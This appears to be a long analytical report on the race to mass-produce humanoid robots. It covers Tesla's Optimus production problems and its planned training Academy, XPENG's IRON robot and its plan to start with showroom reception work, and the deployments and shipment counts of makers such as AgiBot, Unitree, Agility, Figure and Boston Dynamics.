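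Increasing production was causing problems. The hands were fragile and broke, parts arrived at the assembly line out of alignment, and suppliers could not maintain quality as orders grew. These problems make each other worse. A technician adjusting a robot by hand might get a slightly misshapen gear to work, but an automated line has nobody to notice and correct it.

The robots also could not generalise. Tesla kept most of them in-house for testing, training and data collection. A smaller number worked in its factories, running programs for specific tasks in tightly controlled, supervised areas. In July, Musk had dismissed other companies' impressive videos as pre-programmed or remote-controlled and said Optimus would be the first humanoid to do general work. According to The Information, Tesla's own factory robots were still pre-programmed two months later.

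The V3 robots on Tesla's line preceded the version it meant to sell, which would have to pass stricter tests of durability and reliability. That is hard to reconcile with Tesla's October statement that its process could make a commercial product, unless Tesla meant only that the manufacturing steps worked, not that the robots would last long enough.

Other outlets soon repeated the story. *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026) appeared on an investment site four days later. According to its headline, Tesla still could not get the hands to work. The article probably drew on the same report, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

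Tesla's own statements are better corroboration. On the October call, an Optimus engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware and that the custom gears still raised concerns about reliability. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and unlike skin they do not heal. Musk also said Tesla was still working through problems with the basic structure of the AI's neural network. Within four weeks, the company had confirmed that the hands, the durability and the AI all needed work, but it had not confirmed the production rate.

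That rate is plausible, but the figures are imprecise. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 a week, and Tesla kept it up from the beginning of August until 21 October, it would have built roughly 3,500 to 5,800 robots, a large fleet for the field. Tesla would then have made thousands of humanoids before announcing the first ones of production quality, which suggests that it regarded the earlier ones as test units.

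### The Optimus Academy

Optimus has no human drivers to supply training data as Tesla's cars do, so Tesla plans to collect it at the Academy. "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi," Musk said in October. He wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots there to practise a wide range of tasks and record what happens, and Tesla has said that the first robots off the Fremont line will go to the Academy.

In July, Elluswamy described a training plan that ends with practice. The broadest material is internet video of people at home and at work. Tesla adds recordings of its own factory workers, whom Elluswamy compared to the drivers in its car fleet. Stanciuc cites an October Business Insider story that trainers at Fremont wore helmets with cameras to record tasks for the robot. A dedicated team then supplies a relatively small number of high-quality demonstrations for post-training, when engineers refine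 a network already trained on broader data.

All this should teach the robot roughly what to do. But a video of a worker pressing a connector into place doesn't show how hard the fingers push, only where they go, and no human recording captures the friction in Optimus's gears. Elluswamy expects practice to close "any minor form factor gaps" between people and the robot. Calling the gaps minor seems optimistic for work that involves contact, which also gave OpenAI's Dactyl a lot of trouble.

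In the Academy, training switches to reinforcement learning. 易 says Tesla will combine practice on real robots with practice in simulation. Musk and Elluswamy call the process self-play, a term from game-playing AI, where a program improves by competing against copies of itself. Optimus has no opponent, so "practice" is more accurate. Musk compared the robots to toddlers, who start out wobbly and learn by playing.

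Ten thousand robots working at the same time would record 500 hours of data in three minutes. Figure reported using the same amount for its Helix system, but the two totals are not equivalent, because an hour of unskilled attempts is less useful for training a policy than an hour of skilled demonstration. Still, failures are useful in reinforcement learning, and no company could produce that many of them with a few dozen robots.

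Unlike collecting driving data, having robots practice in the real world requires a person or machine to put the objects back after every attempt. It also requires a way to tell whether the attempt succeeded, which is easy for putting a block in a box but harder for folding a shirt neatly or plugging in a connector, which can look seated but be loose. Tesla has not explained how it will do either at this scale.

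Breakage could be a worse problem. On the October call, Musk mentioned the need to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month. If the hands lasted only a month under constant practice, a 10,000-robot Academy would use up 20,000 hands a month, while building 500 new robots a week would take only about 4,300. Tesla would need most of its hand production to keep the Academy running. The real lifetime may be much longer, and Tesla could replace fingers instead of whole hands, but fragile hands would slow training as well as sales.

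### How long the Academy would take to fill

Musk has tied the AI's progress to the factory's output, so the production rate largely determines when large-scale practice can begin. At a constant rate, the robots would take this long to build:

| Robots built per week | Time to build 10,000 | Time to build 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 33 weeks | 67 weeks |
| 500 | 20 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
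| 20,000 | half a week | 1 week |

Counting from 21 October, Tesla would build 10,000 robots by about 10 March 2027 and 20,000 by late July at 500 a week. At 300 a week, it would reach 10,000 in mid-June 2027 and 20,000 at the end of January 2028, which is after it hopes to begin outside deliveries. Each date would be about 12 weeks earlier if the robots built from August to October also join the Academy, and later if robots break or Tesla sends them to work elsewhere.

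Tesla plans to raise output above 500 robots a week. To reach 20,000 a week in a year, it would have to double output about every ten weeks. At that rate of growth, it would build another 10,000 robots in a little over 12 weeks and a total of 20,000 in about 19. The managers' target of 1,000 a week by the end of December fits this schedule almost exactly. Output reportedly grew faster between the second quarter and August, by about tenfold, but going from dozens to hundreds is easier than going from hundreds to thousands, because a supplier can inspect a few hundred gears individually.

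Even the slower cases leave some time for practice before the end of 2027 if the smaller Academy is enough, but nobody can say whether it is. Musk may have based his range on a calculation about data or only on how many robots the factory could build. Tesla has not published results showing how much a policy improves as more robots practise. Measuring that improvement from 100 robots to 1,000 would provide useful evidence, and Tesla probably has enough robots to do it.

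Tesla could test the idea more cheaply by first solving a few tasks with a few hundred robots. It would probably reply that practicing a few tasks produces only narrow skills, and that a robot becomes general only by meeting thousands of different situations. That may be right, but if the problem lies in the architecture, which Musk says is unfinished, 20,000 robots would collect data for a network that cannot yet make good use of it. The data would still be useful after engineers changed the network, but the robots might not be if the change also required different sensors or hands.

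Money seems to be less of a barrier for Tesla than time. If each early robot cost $50,000 to build (an illustrative figure), 20,000 of them would cost $1 billion, about 5 percent of Tesla's planned capital spending for 2026. Few humanoid start-ups could afford to build that many robots before training them.

### A new computer in the middle of the ramp

Tesla plans to put AI5, its next processor, into Optimus around April 2027. In July, Musk said he hoped to produce the chip in volume around mid-2027 and that Optimus would get it first. Both dates are possible if Tesla starts with early chips, but then only some of the robots built that spring may have them.

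A faster processor would let Optimus run a larger network on board, or the same network more times per second. Either should help with handling objects, where a late correction can mean a dropped part. But at 300 to 500 robots a week, Tesla would build around 7,000 to 11,600 between the October call and the start of April, all with older computers. Those robots could make up half or more of the Academy.

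Tesla has dealt with a similar mismatch in its cars. For vehicles with its older AI3 computer, it released a reduced version of FSD made by distillation, or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. It could do the same for the first Optimus robots, or replace their computers if the new board fits, but it has not said which it will do. Older robots can also keep collecting data whatever software they run, although their practice is most useful when they make the same kinds of mistakes as the policy Tesla is trying to improve.

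Musk also promised in October that within a month or two he would release a video of Optimus doing tasks without pre-programming. Such a video would give some evidence of whether the AI can generalise, which is the weakest point in Tesla's case, but even a very good one would not show how long the hands last.

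## XPENG's case for a robot built from car technology

XPENG, an electric-car maker based in Guangzhou in southern China, is making a similar bet to Tesla's with much less money. It delivered 118,390 cars in the third quarter of 2026 (Monika, 2026, *XPENG posts record Q3 revenue and vehicle deliveries*), a little over a quarter of Tesla's recent quarterly average. It lost 870 million yuan that quarter and had cash reserves of 45.4 billion yuan, or $6–7 billion (黄, 2026, *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*), compared with Tesla's $43.5 billion in June.

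XPENG's chairman and chief executive, He Xiaopeng, wants to make the car business profitable so that it can pay for "physical AI", AI that controls machines such as cars and robots. In June he took direct control of the robot business in a memo that Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Issues Internal Memo* (2026) describes as the start of a final 200-day sprint to mass production. Outside investors, including Tencent and Alibaba, have since put in more than $900 million. XPENG's *More than $900 million raised* (2026) values the robotics division at over $6.3 billion after that investment, so these investors own about a seventh of it.

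He Xiaopeng gives robots the same priority as cars, partly because he fears new competitors. In Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), he predicts that the biggest threat to carmakers will be a company that masters robotics first and then starts making cars.

He Xiaopeng also expects robots to be a better business than cars. 孙 (2026), in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*, reports that he plans to charge more than 300,000 yuan for XPENG's humanoid, IRON, at a margin of about 50 percent, nearly four times the margin on the company's cars. He must mean gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, because the gross margin on the cars was 13.1 percent in the third quarter. At a price of 300,000 yuan, IRON would then cost about 150,000 yuan to make. XPENG's revenue per car was about 183,000 yuan that quarter, so an average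 car cost about 159,000 yuan to make. He Xiaopeng is in effect predicting that a robot will cost about as much to build as a car and sell for much more.

If XPENG made 150,000 yuan of gross profit on each robot, it would need to sell about 76,000 a year to match the gross profit from its cars at the third-quarter rate. He Xiaopeng thinks the robot business could overtake the car business in profit within three to five years. Brian Gu, XPENG's vice-chairman and co-president, says the company might deliver more robots than cars in the long run.

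The price is the least certain part of this calculation. Kitson (2026) reports in *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027* that Gu expects IRON to cost about the same as XPENG's cars, which sell for 119,800 to 309,800 yuan. A price in the middle of that range would cut the margin to about 30 percent. XPENG plans to announce the price when it launches the robot in 2027.

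### What carries over from cars

The Turing chip, XPENG's own AI processor, is the clearest example of shared technology. IRON has three of them. The Zhongyu 08, a Volkswagen model built in China, has two, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026). Building 30,000 IRON robots would take 90,000 chips. A robotics start-up would have to recover the whole cost of designing its chip from a run that size, while XPENG can spread the cost across its robots, its cars and Volkswagen's cars. Gu is also open to selling the chips to other robot makers, so XPENG could make some money from humanoids even if IRON failed.

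XPENG also draws on its car business for staff and factory methods. Nearly 10,000 people from the car division are supporting the robot's development, and He Xiaopeng says XPENG will spend almost 3 billion yuan on robot research and development this year. The whole company spent 2.85 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter, so robots may account for about a quarter of the annual total. On the assembly line, XPENG uses more than 600 AI-based quality checks and over 1,000 tests to automotive standards, according to Monika (2026) in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*. Tesla's trouble with misaligned parts suggests how useful such checks could be.

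Even so, Jin (2026) reports in *XPeng признала* that XPENG has said creating robots is 20 times harder than developing cars. The figure can't be a measurement, but it would be odd for XPENG to offer it if most of the work on cars carried over to robots. XPENG (2026) counts eight years of research and eight generations of prototypes, some with four legs, before IRON reached a production line. He Xiaopeng says the company had no model to follow when it built that line.

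Experience with cars only partly helps XPENG make a robot safe. Carmakers know how to design backup systems, but XPENG's cars have never needed one for balance. A car can usually brake and stand still when its computer fails, while a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto a customer. XPENG has therefore given IRON an independent backup controller to keep it upright if the main computer fails, according to *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026).

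*小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* (孙, 2026) reports that He Xiaopeng said on XPENG's November results call that AI companies entering robotics would also need a body, large-scale manufacturing and sales, high-quality data, and computing power both on the robot and in the cloud. He said that robots need data on touch, pressure and temperature as well as pictures, and that a model's abilities do not easily become reliable work without hardware in real settings. This is a good argument against a company that has only a model. But XPENG's cars don't supply touch data either, so it has to collect data on handling objects almost from scratch, much as OpenAI does.

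### IRON's body

IRON is 170 centimetres tall and weighs 62 kilograms. The first version, which XPENG showed in November 2024, was 178 centimetres tall and weighed 70 kilograms, according to evmagz. The lower weight reduces the load on the leg motors and makes a fall less dangerous to anyone nearby.

XPENG counts 76 degrees of freedom, including 21 in each hand, three in the neck, and nine in the hips and waist. Two human-like arms would use 14 of the remaining 22, and the other eight would be enough for two knees, two ankles and a joint in each set of toes. He Xiaopeng credits the toes for the robot's light step. They are passive, bending under the robot's weight without a motor, so if XPENG includes them in its total, the robot can't control all 76 degrees of freedom.

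IRON's stated number of degrees of freedom has fallen with each version. AAP's *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, a company release, gave the first IRON 200 degrees of freedom from 60 joints. An ordinary joint allows at most three rotations, so 60 joints could provide only 180, and XPENG must have been counting something else as well. The 2025 version had 82, with 22 in each hand. XPENG seems to have changed how it counts and perhaps removed a few joints that added little, so the robot has probably not become clumsier. This is a reason not to rank humanoids by their degrees of freedom.

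The hands are the size of a person's. CGTN (2025) attributes this to a small harmonic joint, a gear in which a thin flexible ring turns inside a rigid one, greatly reducing speed with very little slack. XPENG says the current hands let the robot perform 33 kinds of operation, but He Xiaopeng admits that the hands' abilities are at an early stage.

IRON has a skeleton of steel and magnesium-aluminium alloy, covered by what XPENG calls muscles and skin. The muscles appear to be padding, since XPENG's releases describe a flexible lattice that encloses the body and list separate "motion modules" as core components. The padding gives the robot a human outline and softens collisions. More than 1,500 sensing points detect touch, and XPENG says they cover over 80 percent of key areas such as the arms, hips and legs. A shop robot needs touch sensing because people will bump into it from behind. The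 covering may make the joint motors harder to cool, because padding traps heat.

The flexible spine lets the upper body lean and twist while the robot walks, as a person's does. A stiff torso would be simpler and probably good enough for carrying boxes. Similarly, a curved display in the head matters little in a warehouse but is useful for showing expressions to a customer. XPENG has designed much of the body for use near people, which makes most sense given the first jobs the company has chosen for the robot.

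IRON will go into production with a solid-state battery, which replaces the flammable liquid in an ordinary lithium battery with a solid material. That should make a fire less likely after a fall. Faisal gives an energy density of more than 300 watt-hours per kilogram. At an average draw of 500 watts (an illustrative figure), 90 minutes of work would use 0.75 kilowatt-hours, which about 2.5 kilograms of battery could store. XPENG says IRON can recharge itself while standing or sitting, and that 20 minutes of charging is enough for 90 minutes of work. At that rate, it could work about 82 percent of the time, or a little over eight hours of a ten-hour shop day.

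The three Turing chips provide 2,250 TOPS, or trillions of simple operations per second. CGTN gave 3,000 for the 2025 robot, but Electrek (2025) already reported 2,250 that November, and the lower figure fits the 1,500 that Volkswagen gets from two chips. XPENG wants most of the computing on board so that the robot reacts quickly, can find its way without a connection and keeps customers' data private. TOPS figures measure the chips' capacity for arithmetic, so a robot with twice as many is not necessarily better at picking things up.

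All of these specifications come from XPENG. Outsiders could easily check the height and weight, and they could count the powered joints by taking a robot apart. The battery's density, the touch coverage and the charging time will be harder to verify until customers have used IRON for a few months.

### How the AI divides the work

XPENG announced a new design for its AI on 25 November 2026, at its annual AI Day in Guangzhou. Monika describes its three levels, which follow the usual division by speed. System 2 interprets a goal, reasons about it and plans the task. System 1 chooses actions using feedback from the surroundings and the robot's body. System 0 handles real-time control.

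The same levels can describe a car. System 2 would interpret a request to go to the station, System 1 would choose when to change lanes, and System 0 would control the steering and brakes.

In 2025, XPENG instead described the robot's AI as three models, according to Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025): a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model (which handles pictures and words together), and XPENG's own "vision-language-thinking" model. The vision-language-thinking and vision-language models most likely correspond to what is now System 2, and the action model to System 1. XPENG still uses the name IRON VLM for the software that understands people and controls the robot's expressions. This software works in more than a dozen languages.

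According to Monika, XPENG's cars and robots share computing resources, data systems, and control and safety technology, but each keeps specialised abilities for its own work. That could mean almost anything from two versions of one network to two separate networks trained in the same data centre. Even with separate networks, XPENG could reuse the tools it has from its driving work to sort recordings, find failures and test new models. That would be valuable because such tools are expensive to build, but it would help much less with the robot's hands.

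XPENG hopes for more than that. A day before AI Day, it launched WorldGPT, a "world action model" that also learns from robot arms and boats that XPENG doesn't make. Such models learn how a scene changes when a machine acts in it. If one model can learn this from many kinds of machines, IRON might learn something from cars about how people and objects move, though probably not how hard to squeeze a cup. XPENG also intends to license its AI to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress how widely the technology applies.

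### The robot that viewers took for a person

XPENG unveiled the redesigned IRON on 5 November 2025. Inspenet's *Next-Gen IRON* reports that the robot walked across the stage like a fashion model and that many viewers thought it was a person in disguise. XPENG responded by cutting open the robot's covering on stage to show the machinery inside.

That showed there was no person inside, and the suspicion was good evidence of how natural the walk looked. The soft covering helped the robot look human, but the balance and timing of its steps were an achievement for XPENG's engineers.

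But cutting the robot open could not show who or what was controlling it. A robot can walk that way by following a trained policy, replaying a recorded motion with some balance corrections, or having an operator choose its direction. XPENG had told Electrek that an earlier version's walking was neither pre-programmed nor remote-controlled, but the reporters could not confirm this by watching. The robot also walked on a flat stage with nothing in its hands. It did not have to find its way through a crowd, pick anything up or run for a full working day.

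XPENG seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026) reports that after the catwalk, the company shifted its research from walking to the abilities a job requires.

At the 2026 AI Day, IRON walked on with a microphone, introduced itself and answered questions in Chinese and English. Faisal says the questions were unscripted. XPENG said nobody was controlling the robot remotely, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). The event tested conversation, which matters for reception work, more than the catwalk had, though a robot that could converse in two languages was no longer surprising by 2026. It did not test the hands much.

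### Has mass production begun?

Mass production had not begun by early December 2026, and XPENG had not published a count of the robots it had built.

XPENG opened its production line on 8 September. An IRON robot went through automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). XPENG says it has automated more than 80 percent of the core manufacturing processes. The ceremony showed that the line could complete a working robot, but not how many it can make in a week or how many need repairs afterwards.

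XPENG had been promising since November 2025 to start mass production by the end of 2026. On the results call of 16 November, He Xiaopeng said the company was still preparing for that. Nine days later, at AI Day, he moved the start to January 2027. He also said the first IRON had passed its production validation.

XPENG calls the January milestone "hardware mass production", and He Xiaopeng plans to add new abilities through software updates after the robots leave the factory. Like Tesla, XPENG is settling the design of the body before the AI can do most of what the company wants, so the two approaches are more alike than their robots' different first jobs suggest.

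The first robots will train as sales assistants in some of XPENG's Chinese shops in the first quarter of 2027. A launch for outside business customers should follow in the second quarter, and sales abroad in the second half. In 孙's December article, Gu puts outside sales in the second half, but he may have meant foreign markets. Faisal adds that XPENG plans to deliver another generation of humanoid in the second half of 2027, which could leave the first customers with the older model within months.

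Gu told CNBC that XPENG aims to sell tens of thousands of robots in 2027, and Kitson reports that the line can assemble one every 150 seconds. At that rate, a single eight-hour shift would produce 192 robots a day, or 48,000 in a year of 250 working days. Running day and night all year, the line could make about 210,000. One line running one shift could therefore meet Gu's target if it reaches full speed early in the year, which new lines rarely do.

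Tesla's Fremont line is meant to finish a robot every 30 seconds, five times as fast as XPENG's. XPENG's plans are smaller only in the near term. Ren (2026), in *Race against Tesla*, reports that He Xiaopeng expects to sell a million robots by 2030. Even if XPENG's present line ran without a break from January 2027 to the end of 2030, it would make only about 840,000, so the company would need to speed it up or build another.

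### Reception before factory work

Tesla wants Optimus to start with industrial jobs, but XPENG has chosen to start IRON with greeting visitors, showing them around and explaining products, and plans to add training, livestreaming and hosting events. *XPeng's IRON Robot* (Robohorizon, 2025) reports that XPENG tried industrial tasks and decided they were not yet economical, given the cost and wear of the hands. Xinhua also lists inspections and handling small items among the early uses.

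Both companies also plan to use their first robots themselves, but Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 in its Academy, while XPENG intends about 98 percent of its robots for outside businesses. If XPENG built 30,000 in 2027, it would keep only about 600 and have to find buyers for the other 29,400 in the nine months after the launch. It would be selling a product whose usefulness it will have tested in its own shops for about three months. XPENG's plan therefore depends more on customers' opinions than Tesla's does, even at a smaller volume.

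XPENG intends to earn more than a single payment from each robot. He Xiaopeng plans to charge for software and for tokens, the units used to measure how much an AI model reads and writes, and to let other developers sell skills through an online store. He would rather sell a standard product to small and medium-sized businesses than do custom projects for large ones. That depends heavily on the robot's ability to generalise, because a small shop can't pay engineers to adapt it to the shop's layout and stock.

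Whether a shop should want one depends partly on wages. If a receptionist cost 80,000 yuan a year (again an illustrative figure), a 300,000-yuan robot would have to replace the receptionist completely for almost four years to pay for itself, excluding any subscription. But a robot can work longer hours. In a shop open 12 hours a day, seven days a week, IRON would be available for about 69 hours a week after charging, as much as 1.7 people on 40-hour weeks, which would cut the payback time to a little over two years. This assumes that the robot does everything a receptionist does, which for now it surely will not.

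One objection is that these jobs demand little of a humanoid. Visitors can read about a car's range on a touchscreen, and a much cheaper robot on wheels can lead them across a flat showroom floor. Neither task requires legs or hands with 42 degrees of freedom. If IRON succeeds at reception work, its success may come mostly from a language model and from the body's novelty, which wears off.

XPENG's He Xiaopeng reasonably argues that guiding people in shops and museums already makes better economic sense than industrial work, which requires more capable and cheaper hands. Robots that work around the public must be safe and designed so that people are comfortable near them. He says he does not want "a giant toy", and he expects the same robots to take on harder jobs as their software improves. IRON cannot work in the rain, and he admits that it "won't be a perfect employee" and is best suited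 to steady, repetitive tasks for now.

The answer is convincing as a reason to start with reception, but less so as a way to prepare for harder work, because a robot mostly learns from what it does. A year in showrooms would give XPENG a lot of experience with crowds, accents, interruptions, falls and worn-out joints, which a laboratory could not easily supply. It would provide few examples of gripping, inserting or lifting unless IRON also carried things there. XPENG does not depend on the shops alone, since it also trains robots for 15 categories of job at a separate data facility. But the first jobs will give the least practice to the hands, which He Xiaopeng considers the robot's least developed part.

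There is little evidence so far. Eight IRONs worked on XPENG's stand at the Guangzhou car show from 27 November, where they greeted visitors, guided them around and explained the cars. People at a car show are likely to enjoy a humanoid whether or not it helps them. The trials in ordinary shops should provide better evidence, especially if XPENG publishes how often staff have to step in.

Both companies plan to bring robots into homes later. Kitson reports that Gu expects IRON to enter homes within one to two years, while TechNode reports that He Xiaopeng expects broader household use around 2029 or later, once the robots are safe and can do practical tasks. The two forecasts are just about compatible if Gu means the first few homes. He Xiaopeng's is easier to believe because he says the robot's hands are not ready, and housework needs them.

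## The makers that already sell humanoids

Tesla and XPENG both hope to deliver humanoids to outside customers in 2027. Other makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

A company that sells early learns which tasks customers will pay for. Customers can compare a robot's cost with the wages it saves, and will stop renting it if it costs too much. Daily use also breaks parts that survive in a laboratory, where engineers may run a robot for an hour and then adjust it. But the company risks learning mainly what its first customers need, such as a robot that can dance in a theme park.

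### Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, competes on price. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) lists prices, before tax and shipping, of $4,900 for the cheapest R1, $13,500 for the G1 and $29,900 for the H2. Most buyers want a few robots for research, teaching or entertainment. A university that buys a G1 often wants to write its own software, so Unitree can sell it good hardware without having solved the AI.

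Unitree is already profitable. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at 1.82 billion yuan and its net profit at 387 million, a 21 percent margin, though both figures include its four-legged robots. Its prospectus for its August stock market listing reported sales of 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average of about 166,400 yuan, or $25,000. That is nearly twice the G1's list price, so many customers must have bought larger or better-equipped models.

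AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, ranks first in humanoid shipments in all the main 2026 counts. It announced its 10,000th robot in March 2026, and Global Times reports that it had built 20,000 by September. Its revenue for the first half of the year was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million), almost double its total for 2025.

Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) describes some of the work AgiBot's robots do. Since 24 September, more than 300 have performed and led educational tours at a Chimelong theme park in southern China. Another 100 guide shoppers in ASDA stores, where the half-size X2 works over ten hours a day. At a Longcheer factory in Nanchang, the G2 checks the quality of tablets, including their sound and radio emissions, at the pace of the production line. The G2 has wheels, so its success there is evidence that its arms and AI can do the job, but not that a robot with legs could.

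An AgiBot executive said at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon that more than 1,000 of the company's robots work in Chinese factories, which would be about one in twenty of the robots it has built.

UBTech, in Shenzhen, concentrates more on factories. It sold 921 full-size humanoids for 590 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to its half-year report, as cited by Modern Robotics & A.I. That is about 640,000 yuan ($96,000) each, but the revenue includes services, so the robots themselves cost less. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory model, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It has also launched the U1, a lifelike robot for reception work, which suggests it sees the same opportunity there as XPENG does.

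### Digit in the warehouse

Agility, an American company, makes a two-legged robot called Digit. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic containers from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. The logistics company GXO runs the site and pays for Digit as a service instead of buying it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the first trial to late 2023 and the commercial agreement to June 2024.

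GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there. That would average about 165 per working day over the 28 months to October 2026. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds could move that many in an hour. The true rate is probably higher, since Digit may have reached 100,000 well before October, but the total alone doesn't show that Digit is fast enough to replace a worker.

Agility listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, raising about $465 million, and had to publish its finances. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found that Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year and sold no robots. Agility's filing lists nine committed facilities but only three robots at its main customer, presumably GXO. If those three robots earned all the revenue, each brought in just under $10,000 a month.

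Agility also reports 65,000 hours of robot operation. Three robots running day and night from June 2024 to October 2026 would have logged only about 61,000 hours, so the total must include other robots, and perhaps tests. Companies should say how many of the hours they report were paid work.

Agility's largest order is for 1,000 robots at $300,000 each, or $300 million in total, due to ship in 2027. The buyer is a related party, with ties to Agility beyond this purchase, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated buyer.

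GXO's decision to use Digit at more sites is better evidence, because the company has more than two years' experience with the robot. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Digit will start work in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, early in 2027. GXO isn't committed to one supplier, though. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO may also take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from Apptronik, another American maker, over four years if trials succeed.

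### Figure's 11 months at BMW

Figure, which ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, has published the most complete account of a humanoid at work. Its second-generation robot, Figure 02, spent 11 months at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture. An ordinary industrial robot arm then welded the parts and fed them into the main line.

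Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives these totals:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Schedule | 10-hour shifts, Monday to Friday |
| Running time | More than 1,250 hours |
| Parts loaded | More than 90,000 |
| Cars that used the parts | More than 30,000 |
| Distance walked | More than 200 miles (estimate) |

The numbers are consistent. Three parts per car matches the task, since the robot loads three parts for each weld. At 50 hours a week, 1,250 hours is 25 weeks. Figure tested at the plant for about four months before starting full daily operation, which leaves roughly seven months, or 30 weeks. The running time is therefore plausible if Figure counted the hours of the workstation rather than of each robot.

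Figure's target for a complete cycle was 84 seconds, including 37 seconds to load the parts. At that speed, 30,000 cars would take 700 hours. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, so they spent much of that time waiting for the line, working more slowly or recovering from problems. Some waiting is normal in a factory, and the early cycles were probably slower.

Figure also aimed for more than 99 percent correct loads per shift and no human interventions. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles, so 99 percent accuracy would still allow four bad loads. To meet both targets, the robot would have to notice and correct those errors itself. Figure published the targets but not how often people intervened.

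The forearm failed more often than any other part of the hardware. It had to fit three degrees of freedom, their motors and moving cables into a narrow space that was hard to cool. For Figure 03, the company redesigned the wrist electronics to remove a circuit board and the moving cables that had caused trouble. Selling early can expose faults like this one, which a few hours of demonstrations might never have revealed.

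In June 2026, BMW gave Figure 03 a different job, called parts sequencing. Küstür (2026) explains in *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu* that parts arrive mixed together in large containers, and the robot picks them out one at a time, placing them on trolleys in the order the assembly line needs. An automated vehicle then takes them to the line. This requires more recognition and more varied grips than loading the same three pieces of metal. BMW's willingness to try a harder task after 11 months counts in Figure's favour, but neither company has published comparable results for it yet.

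### Atlas for Hyundai and NEO for homes

After years of making research robots that could run and do backflips, Boston Dynamics introduced a commercial version of its humanoid Atlas in January 2026. It is about 1.9 metres tall, weighs 90 kilograms and can lift 50 kilograms. The company said it had committed all its 2026 deliveries to its majority owner, Hyundai, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Neither is a typical buyer choosing among competing robots.

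Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its car factory in Georgia for parts sequencing from 2028 and for assembly from 2030. It also wants a factory by 2028 that can make 30,000 robots a year. BMW and Hyundai have chosen the same early job for two different robots, which suggests that parts sequencing is valuable, and perhaps that it is one of the few car-factory jobs humanoids can nearly do.

1X, in which OpenAI has a stake, is trying to sell to households first. It opened orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, with American deliveries planned for 2026. NEO weighs only 30 kilograms and has a soft covering. When Joanna Stern tried it for The Wall Street Journal that October, a 1X employee controlled it remotely, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

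Homes are a hard place to start because every kitchen is different and most chores are worth little money. Even 1X, the maker most committed to homes, is looking for industrial customers. In December 2025 it agreed to offer up to 10,000 robots to companies owned by its investor EQT.

### How many humanoids have shipped

Research firms disagree about the size of the market, partly because they define a humanoid differently. These are the main counts, with the shares of the two largest makers:

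| Research firm | Period | Total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | 13,000 | 5,168 (39%) | 4,200 (32%) |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | 16,000 | 31% | 27% |
| IDC | 2025 | 18,000 | 5,200 (29%) | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 | 8,400 (44%) | 5,900 (31%) |
| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | 22,000 | 9,700 (43%) | 7,000 (31%) |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 25,000 | 8,600 (35%) | 5,000 (20%) |
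| Counterpoint | Third quarter of 2026 | 16,000 | 28.8% | 26.1% |

Omdia, Counterpoint and IDC count different things, and many of the "humanoids" in their totals are child-sized or have no legs. Omdia's figures, reported by TechNode (2026), cover "general-purpose embodied robots", and according to China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), AgiBot's range in the report includes wheeled models. Robotics & Automation News (2026) describes Counterpoint's 2025 figure as installations, meaning robots in place at customers, while Counterpoint Research (2026) counts shipments for 2026. Counterpoint's ranking also includes Galbot's wheeled robots. IDC counts shipments of all sizes, and CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots in 2025 were full-size.

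The three firms' estimates of 2025 shipments are close for AgiBot but differ more for other makers. The firms may have undercounted Unitree, whose prospectus gives 5,215 sales. That is about a thousand more than Omdia's estimate for Unitree, and slightly more than either Omdia's or IDC's estimate for AgiBot. Sales and shipments can fall in different years, so the figures may not be directly comparable, but they leave some doubt about whether AgiBot led in 2025.

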